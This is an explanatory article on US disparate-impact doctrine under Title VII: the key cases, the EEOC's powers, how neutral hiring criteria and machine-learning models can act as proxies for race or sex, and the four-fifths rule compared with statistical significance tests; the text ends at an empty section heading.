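# Disparate impact in US employment law: how the EEOC and the courts treat neutral hiring criteria that stand in for race or sex

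## Title VII, the EEOC and the two kinds of discrimination

Under the US employment law doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a hiring rule that never mentions race or sex, and that nobody adopted out of prejudice, if the rule screens out one group more than another and the job does not justify it. The doctrine is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with fifteen or more employees to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency created by the same statute, enforces Title VII, and workers can also sue on their own behalf. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in 1971 and narrowed it in 1989, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

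In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's version of disparate-impact doctrine is unconstitutional. The opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the legal news service JURIST pointed out in *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*.

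### One rule, two claims

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is usually read as requiring no intent. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as covering practices that employers do not intend to be discriminatory but that "in fact have a disproportionately adverse effect on minorities."

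Suppose a delivery company starts requiring its drivers to have a high school diploma. If the manager chose that requirement because fewer Black applicants in the area have diplomas, it is disparate treatment, even if the wording is neutral. Evidence of the manager's motive could include emails, the timing of the change, and exceptions made for white applicants. Now suppose the manager chose the requirement because he thinks graduates are more reliable. A disparate treatment claim fails because he had no discriminatory motive. A disparate impact claim depends instead on how many Black and white applicants the rule excludes and whether a diploma is relevant to driving a van.

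A rule can survive either claim and still fail the other. If graduates do make better drivers, the well-meaning manager may have a complete defence. It is not available to the ill-meaning manager, because section 703(k)(2) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs who are unsure which claim they can prove often plead both.

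### Griggs v. Duke Power

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned requirements at the Dan River Steam Station, a Duke Power generating plant in Draper, North Carolina. The plant had 95 employees when the suit began, 14 of them Black. Until 1965, the company openly confined its Black employees there to one of five departments, Labor, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. The requirements at issue in the case remained after that policy ended.

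According to the opinion (FindLaw, 2024), the company began in 1955 to require a high school education for a first assignment to any department except Labor, and for a transfer from Coal Handling to the three "inside" departments. When it dropped the race bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work anywhere but Labor. That September it began to let existing employees without a diploma move to an inside job if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates.

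The Court used two sets of figures to show that Duke Power's requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white males in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black males. The test figures came from another EEOC case, in which 58% of white test takers and 6% of Black test takers passed a battery that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Neither set of figures describes Duke Power's own applicants, which would be a weakness in many later cases. Here, though, the appeals court's majority and its partial dissent had already agreed that white workers did far better on the company's requirements.

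No court found that the company meant to discriminate. The trial court held that the open discrimination had stopped and that the Act did not reach its after-effects. The appeals court disagreed about the after-effects but found no discriminatory purpose in the diploma and test rules, and therefore no violation. The Supreme Court left the finding on purpose alone, although the timing may look suspicious, since the company added the tests on July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect. The Court also noted in the company's favour that it paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

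The Supreme Court reversed because intent was the wrong test. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation." An employer whose requirement shuts out Black workers must therefore show that the requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question," and Duke Power could not. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance; a vice president testified only that the company thought they would generally improve the workforce. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to work satisfactorily and win promotions without diplomas. Every justice who took part joined the opinion.

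The company had a textual argument under Section 703(h), which allows "any professionally developed ability test" that an employer has not "designed, intended or used to discriminate." The EEOC had read that clause since 1966 as protecting only job-related tests, and the Court adopted the agency's reading after reviewing the Senate debates. Critics still think the Court misread the statute, because Title VII's central prohibition covers acts done "because of" race, and the Office of Legal Counsel takes those words to refer to motive.

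### Wards Cove and the reply from Congress

*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer but did not explain how heavy it was. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a suit by nonwhite workers at salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska. Filipino workers, hired through a union, and Alaska Natives filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines. The better-paid jobs away from the lines went mainly to white workers, whom the companies hired through offices in Washington and Oregon. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. The plaintiffs claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, but the lower courts rejected the first claim, leaving only disparate impact.

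The Court changed the rules in employers' favour by five votes to four. It rejected the comparison between the two sets of jobs as the wrong statistic and required plaintiffs to trace a disparity to specific hiring practices. It also made those practices easier to justify, since a practice needed only to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" and did not have to be "essential" or "indispensable."

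The most important change was in who has to convince the judge. A party with the burden of production must put forward some evidence, while a party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The Court held that the employer had only the burden of production and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers throughout. If the delivery company's manager testifies that graduates miss fewer shifts and the workers' expert finds no difference, the judge may be unable to tell who is right. The company would then lose under the rule that the appeals court had applied to the canneries, but the workers would lose under *Wards Cove*.

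Writing for the majority, Justice Byron White defended this as ordinary practice because plaintiffs carry the burden of persuasion in most civil suits, including those for disparate treatment, and the statute makes them prove that they lost a job "because of" race. He conceded that some earlier decisions could be read the other way. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun accused the majority of upsetting a "longstanding distribution of burdens of proof" and of demanding separate statistics for each employment practice in a case where nobody could produce them.

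Congress sided mostly with the dissenters. In *The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, it found that *Wards Cove* "has weakened the scope and effectiveness" of federal civil rights protections. One of the Act's stated purposes is to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Supreme Court had used those terms in *Griggs* and its other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The employer must now "demonstrate" the justification, which the amended statute defines as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. If the evidence on justification is evenly balanced in the delivery company's case, the workers therefore win.

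Hart (2011), in *From Wards Cove to Ricci*, describes the Act as Congress's approval of a doctrine that judges had created. But Congress kept the rule that plaintiffs must identify a particular practice, and relaxed it only for decision processes whose elements "are not capable of separation for analysis." It also did not define "business necessity," so courts have to work out the meaning from the older cases. The only legislative history the Act allows them to use on the point is an interpretive memorandum in the Congressional Record.

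### The three steps

The test is now in section 703(k) of Title VII (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)). The plaintiff may be a worker, the EEOC or the Attorney General.

| Step | What someone must prove | Who had to persuade under *Wards Cove* | Who has to persuade since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| 2 | The practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" | Plaintiff, once the employer had produced some evidence of a justification | Employer |
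| 3 | An alternative practice exists, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |

Suppose 90 out of 100 white applicants to the delivery company have diplomas, and 60 out of 100 Black applicants do. The workers first have to prove that the diploma rule, and not some other part of the hiring process, produces the gap. If they fail, the company doesn't have to justify the rule. If they succeed, the company must persuade the court that a diploma is job related for drivers and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the workers can still win by proving that an alternative, such as a road test, would meet the company's needs with a smaller gap, and that the company refuses to use it. Congress required courts to decide what counts as such an alternative under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*.

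The disparate impact test does not apply to a rule against hiring people who currently and knowingly use illegal drugs. Such a rule violates Title VII only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate.

A plaintiff who wins a disparate impact case can recover less than one who proves intentional discrimination. The 1991 Act introduced punitive damages and compensatory damages for harms such as emotional distress, but only for intentional discrimination, and it expressly excludes "an employment practice that is unlawful because of its disparate impact." The same provision allows a jury trial only when the plaintiff seeks those damages, so a plaintiff with only an impact claim cannot use it to get a jury. A judge can still order the employer to stop using the practice, hire or reinstate people, and give them back pay. Back pay can start no earlier than two years before the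 plaintiff filed a charge with the EEOC, and the court subtracts what the person earned in the meantime. The court may also award the winner's legal fees, including the cost of experts. Back pay alone can be large for a class of thousands of rejected applicants, but a single applicant has little money at stake.

### What the EEOC can and cannot do

The President appoints the EEOC's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Most of the agency's work starts with a charge, which a worker must file before suing under Title VII. The deadline is normally 180 days after the alleged discrimination, or 300 days if the worker first went to a state or local agency with authority over the matter. A commissioner can also file a charge. The EEOC notifies the employer within ten days and investigates, with a right to see and copy relevant evidence. If it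 finds reasonable cause to believe the charge, it must first try to settle the matter confidentially. If that fails, it can sue a private employer, and the EEOC describes itself as the only federal agency with authority to investigate and sue private businesses under the federal employment discrimination laws. It refers cases against state or local governments to the Attorney General.

The EEOC cannot order an employer to hire anyone or pay anything; it needs a court order or the employer's agreement. It also cannot block a worker's suit by doing nothing. If it dismisses the charge, or if 180 days pass without a suit or a settlement that includes the worker, it must notify the worker, who then has 90 days to file their own suit.

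The EEOC has even less power over what the law means. Section 713(a) of Title VII authorises it to issue "suitable procedural regulations," on matters such as how to file a charge, but not binding rules about what counts as discrimination. The agency therefore publishes its views as guidelines, manuals and technical advice. In *Griggs* the Court said that such an interpretation deserved "great deference." But in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976) it gave EEOC guidelines less weight than regulations with the force of law, and refused to follow one on pregnancy benefits. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and give an agency's interpretation only as much weight as they find its reasoning persuasive. Nor can the EEOC change the law by withdrawing guidance. After it withdrew its guidance on workplace harassment in January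 2026, the law firm Manatt observed in *EEOC Eliminates 2024 Harassment Guidance* (2026) that the underlying law had apparently not changed.

EEOC guidance has one binding legal effect, which is to protect employers that rely on it. Under section 713(b), an employer escapes liability if it proves that it acted in good faith, in conformity with and in reliance on a written interpretation or opinion of the Commission. The defence holds even if the EEOC later rescinds the document or a court finds it invalid, but it does not cover what an employer does after the rescission. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action ceased to apply on July 6, 2026, and the law firm Venable, in *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), warned employers that they could no longer rely on them for this defence. Under the statute, an employer that followed those guidelines in 2025 keeps its defence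 for that year but could not use it for running the same programme in August 2026.

The most important guidance on hiring criteria is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC had issued its own testing guidelines in 1966 and 1970. In August 1978 it joined the Department of Labor, the Department of Justice and the Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring, in adopting the Uniform Guidelines as a common framework for the proper use of tests and other selection procedures. The Guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts what the job requires. They also contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for when a gap in selection rates is large enough to matter. By October 2026 the EEOC had asked the White House to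 review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

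## What makes a neutral criterion a proxy

People who build prediction software call something a proxy when they measure it in place of something else. According to *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019), developers use proxies when the attribute they care about is impossible or too expensive to observe. The delivery company's diploma rule uses diplomas as a proxy for reliability in this sense. In discrimination law, a proxy usually means a neutral criterion that correlates with a protected trait such as race or sex, so that an employer who selects on the criterion partly selects on the trait. A diploma can also be a proxy in this second sense.

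Whether an employer may use a criterion that is a proxy for race depends on why the employer chose it and on whether, and why, it predicts performance. The term "proxy" covers at least four situations, which Title VII treats differently.

| Relation between the criterion and the trait | Example | Claim that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer chose the criterion in order to exclude a group | A diploma rule adopted because fewer Black applicants have diplomas | Disparate treatment |
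| The criterion predicts performance only because it tracks the trait | A hobby that predicts good reviews only because most people who have it are men | Disparate impact, and disparate treatment if the employer uses it as a stand-in for sex |
| The criterion measures a real need of the job and also correlates with the trait | A lifting test for a job that involves heavy lifting | Disparate impact, but the employer may be able to justify the test |
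| The criterion correlates with the trait and predicts nothing | A limit on how far applicants live from work, when distance makes no difference | Disparate impact, and the employer has no justification |

### Choosing a criterion because of the group

The classic deliberate proxy is the neighbourhood. After state and federal laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of them refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) recounts that many of these firms wanted fewer Black customers, though they gave other reasons in public. An employer that screens home addresses to avoid hiring Black applicants commits disparate treatment, just as if it had turned them away openly, but the applicants have difficulty proving that purpose.

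Proving that an employer knew a neutral criterion would disadvantage women is not enough to prove intentional discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every applicant who was not a veteran. Helen Feeney, a state employee, got the second-highest score in a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans, and the job went to a lower-scoring veteran. More than 98% of the veterans in Massachusetts were men, largely because the United States had never drafted women.

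The legislature knew that most veterans were men, but the Court held that this knowledge did not amount to a discriminatory purpose. Such a purpose requires a decision-maker to act at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group. The Court accepted that an effect this inevitable supports a strong inference that the legislature wanted it, but concluded that the law's history rebutted the inference. The statute had always defined veterans without regard to sex, and it also disadvantaged many men. Justice John Paul Stevens counted 1,867,000 of them, compared with 2,954,000 women.

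Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with Justice William Brennan, read the history differently. Until 1971 the preference had not applied when an agency specifically requested women, and Marshall argued that this exemption had steered women into low-grade clerical and secretarial jobs. He thought this showed that the legislature understood how the preference affected women and chose to soften the effect only for traditionally female work. He would have required the state to prove that sex played no part.

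Feeney sued under the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids a neutral law only if it has a discriminatory purpose. She had no Title VII claim, apparently because Title VII leaves veterans' preference laws in place. Courts define purpose in much the same way for disparate treatment claims under Title VII, but Title VII also lets workers plead disparate impact. A private employer that adopted an absolute preference for veterans without such a law authorizing it might therefore have to justify the preference even if nobody intended to exclude women.

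In *Hazen Paper Company v. Biggins* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a criterion closely related to age. The company fired Walter Biggins, its technical director, when he was 62, apparently a few weeks before his pension would have vested. He sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a separate statute that protects workers aged 40 and over. The appeals court thought a jury could find his age "inextricably intertwined" with the firing, since he had joined at 52 and the pension took ten years to vest.

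The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that age and years of service are "analytically distinct" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1993). A 35-year-old can have ten years' service when a 60-year-old colleague has just been hired. An employer who fires someone purely to save pension money may break federal pension law, but has not fired them because of their age. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether the other evidence was enough to show that age had motivated the company. Biggins claimed only disparate treatment, so the justices did not have to decide whether an employer could be liable for the effect on older workers in general.

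O'Connor allowed that pension status can be a proxy for age if the employer supposes that the two go together and decides to "act accordingly" (quoted in Prince and Schwarcz). If Hazen Paper had fired everyone close to a pension because it wanted a younger workforce, it would have discriminated by age, even though the correlation between age and service would have been the same. In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the plaintiff must prove that age "actually motivated" the decision.

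The employer doesn't need to dislike the group, and it may even be right about the averages. Prince and Schwarcz discuss *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which a city department made women pay more than men for the same monthly pension because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that this was true, but held that the department had violated Title VII by assuming that each woman would match the average. It would follow that an employer who believes women leave jobs sooner, and picks a neutral criterion to capture that difference, commits disparate treatment whether or not the belief is true.

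### Excluding a group without meaning to

Suppose the delivery company considers only drivers who live within ten miles of its depot. Sixty of the 100 applicants from group A live that close, compared with 30 of the 100 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so group B passes at half the rate of group A. The company never used race, and the manager may not know where the two groups live.

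Suppose also that half of the applicants would make good drivers, and that distance has no bearing on which ones. Half of the company's hires would then be good drivers with or without the rule. But the rule turns away 20 good drivers from group A and 35 from group B. A disparate impact claim should succeed even if the manager had no interest in race, because the company cannot show that the rule has anything to do with driving. The company would have an argument if drivers with long commutes were late more often, but it would need evidence that they were.

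Alabama had no such evidence in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1977. Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate in correctional psychology, applied to become a prison guard. A state statute required guards to weigh at least 120 pounds and stand at least 5 feet 2 inches tall, and the state rejected her because she weighed too little. She did not allege that the state had a discriminatory motive for either requirement.

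| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Height of at least 5 feet 2 inches | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| Weight of at least 120 pounds | 22.29% | 2.35% |
| Both, as the trial court calculated | 41.13% | Less than 1% |

The last figure for men must be wrong, because the weight limit alone excludes 2.35% of them. The justices noticed this and put the true figure between 2.35% and 3.63%. The correction makes little difference because 41% of women are excluded, so women pass at about 0.6 times the rate of men with either figure.

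These were national figures for people aged 18 to 79, and Alabama objected that they did not describe its own applicants. The Court replied that a woman who knows she is too short or too light may not apply, so applicant data would leave out the people the rule deters. It also saw no reason to think Alabamians differed much in size from other Americans. The state could have produced better figures but did not try.

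Alabama then argued that guards need strength and that height and weight are related to it, but it offered no evidence of the relationship and did not say how much strength a guard needs. The Court answered that if strength was the real concern, the state could adopt and validate a test that measures it directly. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but warned against reading the decision too broadly. He said another employer might prove that size predicts strength well enough, or might argue that guards need to look strong, which Alabama had not argued at trial.

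Even if Alabama had shown that bigger people are stronger, the link might have existed mostly because bigger people are more often men, rather than because size predicts strength within each sex. In that case, Alabama would have been using size as a proxy for sex. It could have checked by measuring strength and comparing tall and short people of the same sex.

Rawlinson's victory was also limited. The neutral rule failed for lack of evidence, but the Court upheld an openly discriminatory regulation that Alabama adopted during the lawsuit. The regulation kept women out of guard jobs in close contact with inmates at the state's male maximum-security prisons. The Court applied a narrow exception in Title VII that allows sex to be a "bona fide occupational qualification," because it found the prisons so violent and disorganised that women's presence would endanger security. Women were left to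 compete for about a quarter of the guard jobs.

Now suppose the delivery company requires a certificate from a driving course. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants have one, and in group B, 40 of 100 do. In both groups, 80% of applicants with a certificate would succeed in the job, compared with 20% of those without one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | 60, of whom 48 would succeed | 40, of whom 32 would succeed |
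| Without a certificate | 40, of whom 8 would succeed | 60, of whom 12 would succeed |
| All applicants | 100, of whom 56 would succeed | 100, of whom 44 would succeed |

Group B passes at 0.67 times the rate of group A, so the certificate requirement has an adverse impact, though a smaller one than the distance rule. The requirement is also useful, because 80% of applicants with certificates would succeed, compared with half of all applicants. Within each group, the success rate is 80% for applicants with a certificate and 20% for those without one, so the requirement doesn't work by picking out group A. The company therefore has a serious argument that it is job related.

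The requirement still wrongly rejects a larger share of the people in group B who would have succeeded, 12 of 44 (27%), compared with 8 of 56 (14%) in group A. If the company could identify every good driver, it would pass 56 people from group A and 44 from group B, a ratio of 0.79. Part of the gap therefore comes from the certificate's errors, and workers could try to win by proposing a more accurate test, such as a road test.

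### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

An employer building a hiring model from its own records might first delete race and sex from the data. This would not change the distance rule, which never used race, and it may not stop a model from learning to favour men.

Suppose an employer has records on 200 men and 200 women. 70% of the men and 50% of the women got good reviews, perhaps because their managers preferred men. 50% of the men and 10% of the women wrestled in high school. Within each sex, wrestlers and non-wrestlers got good reviews at the same rate, so wrestling has no bearing on job performance.

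If the employer deletes the column for sex, wrestling appears to help predict good reviews. Of the 120 wrestlers, 80 (67%) got good reviews, compared with 160 (57%) of the 280 others. A model that predicts reviews will score wrestlers higher because 100 of the 120 are men. If the employer restored the column, wrestling would add nothing to the prediction. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, in which a variable left in the model picks up the effect of one left out.

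More data makes the problem worse. Suppose the records also mention hunting, which is as common as wrestling among the men and as rare among the women, and the two hobbies are unrelated within each sex. Of the people with both hobbies, 50 are men and 2 are women, and 69% got good reviews. Of those with neither, 50 are men and 162 are women, and 55% got good reviews. With two irrelevant hobbies, the model's predictions are most of the way to the 70% for men and 50% for women that it would have predicted from sex itself. If the employer notices wrestling and deletes it, the model can still use hunting.

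Prince and Schwarcz argue that machine-learning models will keep producing proxies, because they use whatever correlates with the outcome, without any theory of why. Congress anticipated obvious proxies in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids employers to use genetic test results and defines genetic information to include family medical history and visits to a genetic counsellor. A model without any of this information could still use membership of a social media group about genetics. It could also combine location, browsing and shopping data, none of which looks suspicious by itself, so an auditor who reads the list of inputs may find nothing wrong.

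They call the result "virtually inevitable" only when the trait predicts the outcome and the data contain nothing that captures the same information more directly. Car insurers, for example, have used sex because young women drive more safely than young men. If a device in the car records how often the driver brakes suddenly, sex and its proxies add less to a model's predictions. In the wrestling example, if biased managers caused the gap in reviews, an employer could train the model on punctual deliveries instead, and the gap might shrink or disappear.

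Better information doesn't always remove the disparity. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a job that requires height, and a model with no height data that infers applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix. The employer could replace that inference with data on each applicant's height. The model would then select for something the job requires, but as the figures in *Dothard* show, a height requirement can exclude far more women than men.

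### A narrower definition

Prince and Schwarcz consider most of what people call proxy discrimination to be ordinary disparate impact. They reserve the term for a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that harm. Redlining qualifies because the firms wanted the harm. A practice can also qualify without intent if its link to the protected trait is what lets it predict something of legitimate interest to the decision-maker.

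Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers, and its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of those cancers. If the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. The higher prices also fall mainly on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz do not count this as proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer took race into account.

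By the same check, wrestling is a proxy because it no longer predicts success once the employer accounts for sex. The certificate is not a proxy, since it predicts success equally well within each group. The distance rule is of no use to the company, so it is not proxy discrimination either, unless someone adopted it to exclude group B.

Prince and Schwarcz then ask why the trait predicts the outcome. It may be a direct cause, as the gene for Huntington's disease is of the disease. It may stand for something that is hard to measure, as sex does for careful driving. Or it may stand for something measurable that the model lacks, as sex does for height. New data that measures careful driving or height more directly than sex does can weaken the proxies for sex in those examples, but it cannot do the same for the Huntington's gene, which would predict the disease whatever other data the model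 had.

The definition identifies what is wrong with a criterion like wrestling, which correlates with good reviews and would seem valid in a report on the model's accuracy. But it leaves out the distance rule, which harms group B at least as much and has no offsetting benefit. It also departs from common usage. Prince and Schwarcz themselves quote the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who use "proxies" for criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to the job and also happen to track a protected class.

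The check is also hard to do. The employer needs data on the trait it may have deleted, and the answer depends on what else is in the model. Even in the Facebook example, the conclusion about race assumes that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Real criteria usually predict an outcome for several reasons at once. Sex, for example, predicts how long people live partly through hormones, partly through habits such as smoking, and partly through social roles that are difficult to measure. Prince and Schwarcz concede that it is "immensely difficult" to identify proxy discrimination in practice.

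The words "at least in part" would cover a criterion whether it gets a tenth or nine tenths of its predictive power from race, so someone has to decide how much is too much. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers develop caps on a variable's "proxy power" as courts and developers learn more about how variables behave.

Title VII contains no such cap and no separate test for proxies. In a disparate treatment case, the court looks for the employer's motive. An employer that keeps using a model after learning that it disadvantages women probably does not have the necessary motive for that reason alone, although Prince and Schwarcz allow that this might count as intentional. Under *Feeney*, knowledge of the effect can support an inference of purpose but is not the same as purpose. In a disparate impact case, the court looks at the criterion's effect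 and then at the employer's justification. Why the criterion predicts performance matters only as part of that justification.

That could decide a case about wrestling, in which the employer would say that wrestlers get better reviews and the women would say that wrestling is no part of the job and only identifies men. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that disparate impact liability can deal with such criteria. They also describe a mock judicial opinion by James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich about police hiring in the world of the film *Zootopia*. The judge objects that nothing in the record shows whether the model measures fitness for police work or merely identifies each applicant's species. Title VII does not explicitly say whether a correlation alone is enough to justify a criterion, so the answer depends on what courts accept as "job related."

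## How large a disparity counts, and what caused it

A plaintiff in a disparate impact case must first prove that an employment practice causes a disparity, but Title VII doesn't say how large the disparity must be. Enforcement agencies have mainly compared selection rates using the four-fifths rule, while courts have relied more on tests of statistical significance. The two methods can produce opposite results for the same employer, and both results can change depending on which people are compared.

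### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass a selection procedure. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. At the delivery company, 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have diplomas, so the impact ratio for Black applicants under the diploma rule is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67.

The four-fifths rule, in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate, which need not be white or male. Federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher ratio that way.

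The same section allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in minority or female applicants who are not typical of those who usually apply. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period, or at how the same procedure worked for similar employers. A ratio above 0.80 can still show adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms," or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

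Employers are supposed to keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has no such data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. According to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), the White House office that reviews federal paperwork has extended its approval of this record-keeping to June 30, 2029, even though the EEOC wants to rescind the Guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking their numbers, because plaintiffs' lawyers will go on using statistics whatever the agencies do.

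### Whether chance could explain the gap

An employer that drew names from a hat would still rarely select two groups at exactly the same rate. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce. The standard test for two selection rates is the two-proportion z test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the gap would vary if the employer chose at random. z is therefore the observed gap measured in standard deviations. Random selection would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations in either direction about 5% of the time, and a gap of at least three about 0.3% of the time.

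Courts took their threshold of two or three standard deviations from a jury case, *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977, reproduced on FindLaw), in which a prisoner challenged the selection of grand jurors in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688. The standard deviation is simpler here because the test compares a single count with a known share of the population: it is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12. The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that the draw was random if the difference exceeded "two or three" standard deviations.

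The Court repeated the convention three months later in a case about hiring teachers. Both cases were about intentional discrimination, but judges now use the same arithmetic for disparate impact. The threshold of "two or three" standard deviations is vague, and some real disputes fall between the two. At the delivery company, 60 of 100 applicants in group A have the driving certificate and 40 of 100 in group B do, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. Most courts would accept that, since they usually treat about two as enough.

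A high z-score makes chance a poor explanation for the gap. It does not mean that discrimination is 95% likely or rule out other explanations, such as a difference in experience between the two groups.

### When the two measures disagree

The two measures part ways for very small and very large employers.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |
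| Group B selected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1,800 of 10,000 (18%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| z | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Four-fifths rule | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Two or three standard deviations | Chance could explain it | Chance is unlikely to explain it |

At the small employer, the overall selection rate is 16 of 40, or 0.40, and the standard deviation of the gap is √(0.40 × 0.60 × 2/20), or 0.155. The gap of 0.20 is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations. An exact calculation, which suits samples this small better than the z test, shows that random selection would produce a gap at least this wide about a third of the time. If the employer had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

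At the large employer, the overall rate is 0.19 and the standard deviation of the gap is √(0.19 × 0.81 × 2/10,000), or 0.0055. The gap of 0.02 is small, but it equals 3.6 standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in 10,000.

The impact ratio does not depend on the number of applicants, but z grows with the square root of that number. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the small employer would have a z of 4.1. With a tenth as many, the large employer would have a z of 1.1. A large enough employer will therefore have a statistically significant disparity on almost any criterion that groups do not pass at exactly equal rates, while a small employer may never have one, however much its selection rates differ.

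The Guidelines' exceptions deal with part of this conflict. The small employer can argue that its disparity is based on small numbers. Workers at the large employer would have to argue that a gap of two percentage points is practically as well as statistically significant, and the Guidelines do not define practical significance. Group B would have had 200 more hires at group A's rate, but each applicant's chance of a job was only slightly lower, at 18% instead of 20%.

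The Guidelines do not bind courts, which have split on this point. *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (1991) concerned a written exam for promotion to police sergeant, which 455 of 508 white candidates and 50 of 64 Black candidates passed. The impact ratio was 0.87 and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations. The federal appeals court in New York held that the difference in pass rates was too slight to count, partly because the gap would have fallen below two standard deviations if two more Black candidates had passed.

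The federal appeals court in Boston took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The city's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white officers' tests. Since about 99% of both groups passed, the impact ratio was also about 0.99, far above four fifths. But the gap was statistically significant, and the court held that this was enough for the first step. It declined to require practical significance as well because it saw no precise way to define the term. Because the four-fifths rule compares only pass rates, the ratio barely reflects the fact that Black officers failed more than four times as often as white officers.

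Small samples cause less disagreement. In *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985), the federal appeals court in Boston rejected a finding of disparate impact based on a gap in pass rates because no one had tested whether chance could explain the gap. Workers at the small employer would probably lose on these figures alone, and would need several years of hiring data or evidence from elsewhere.

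### Compared with whom

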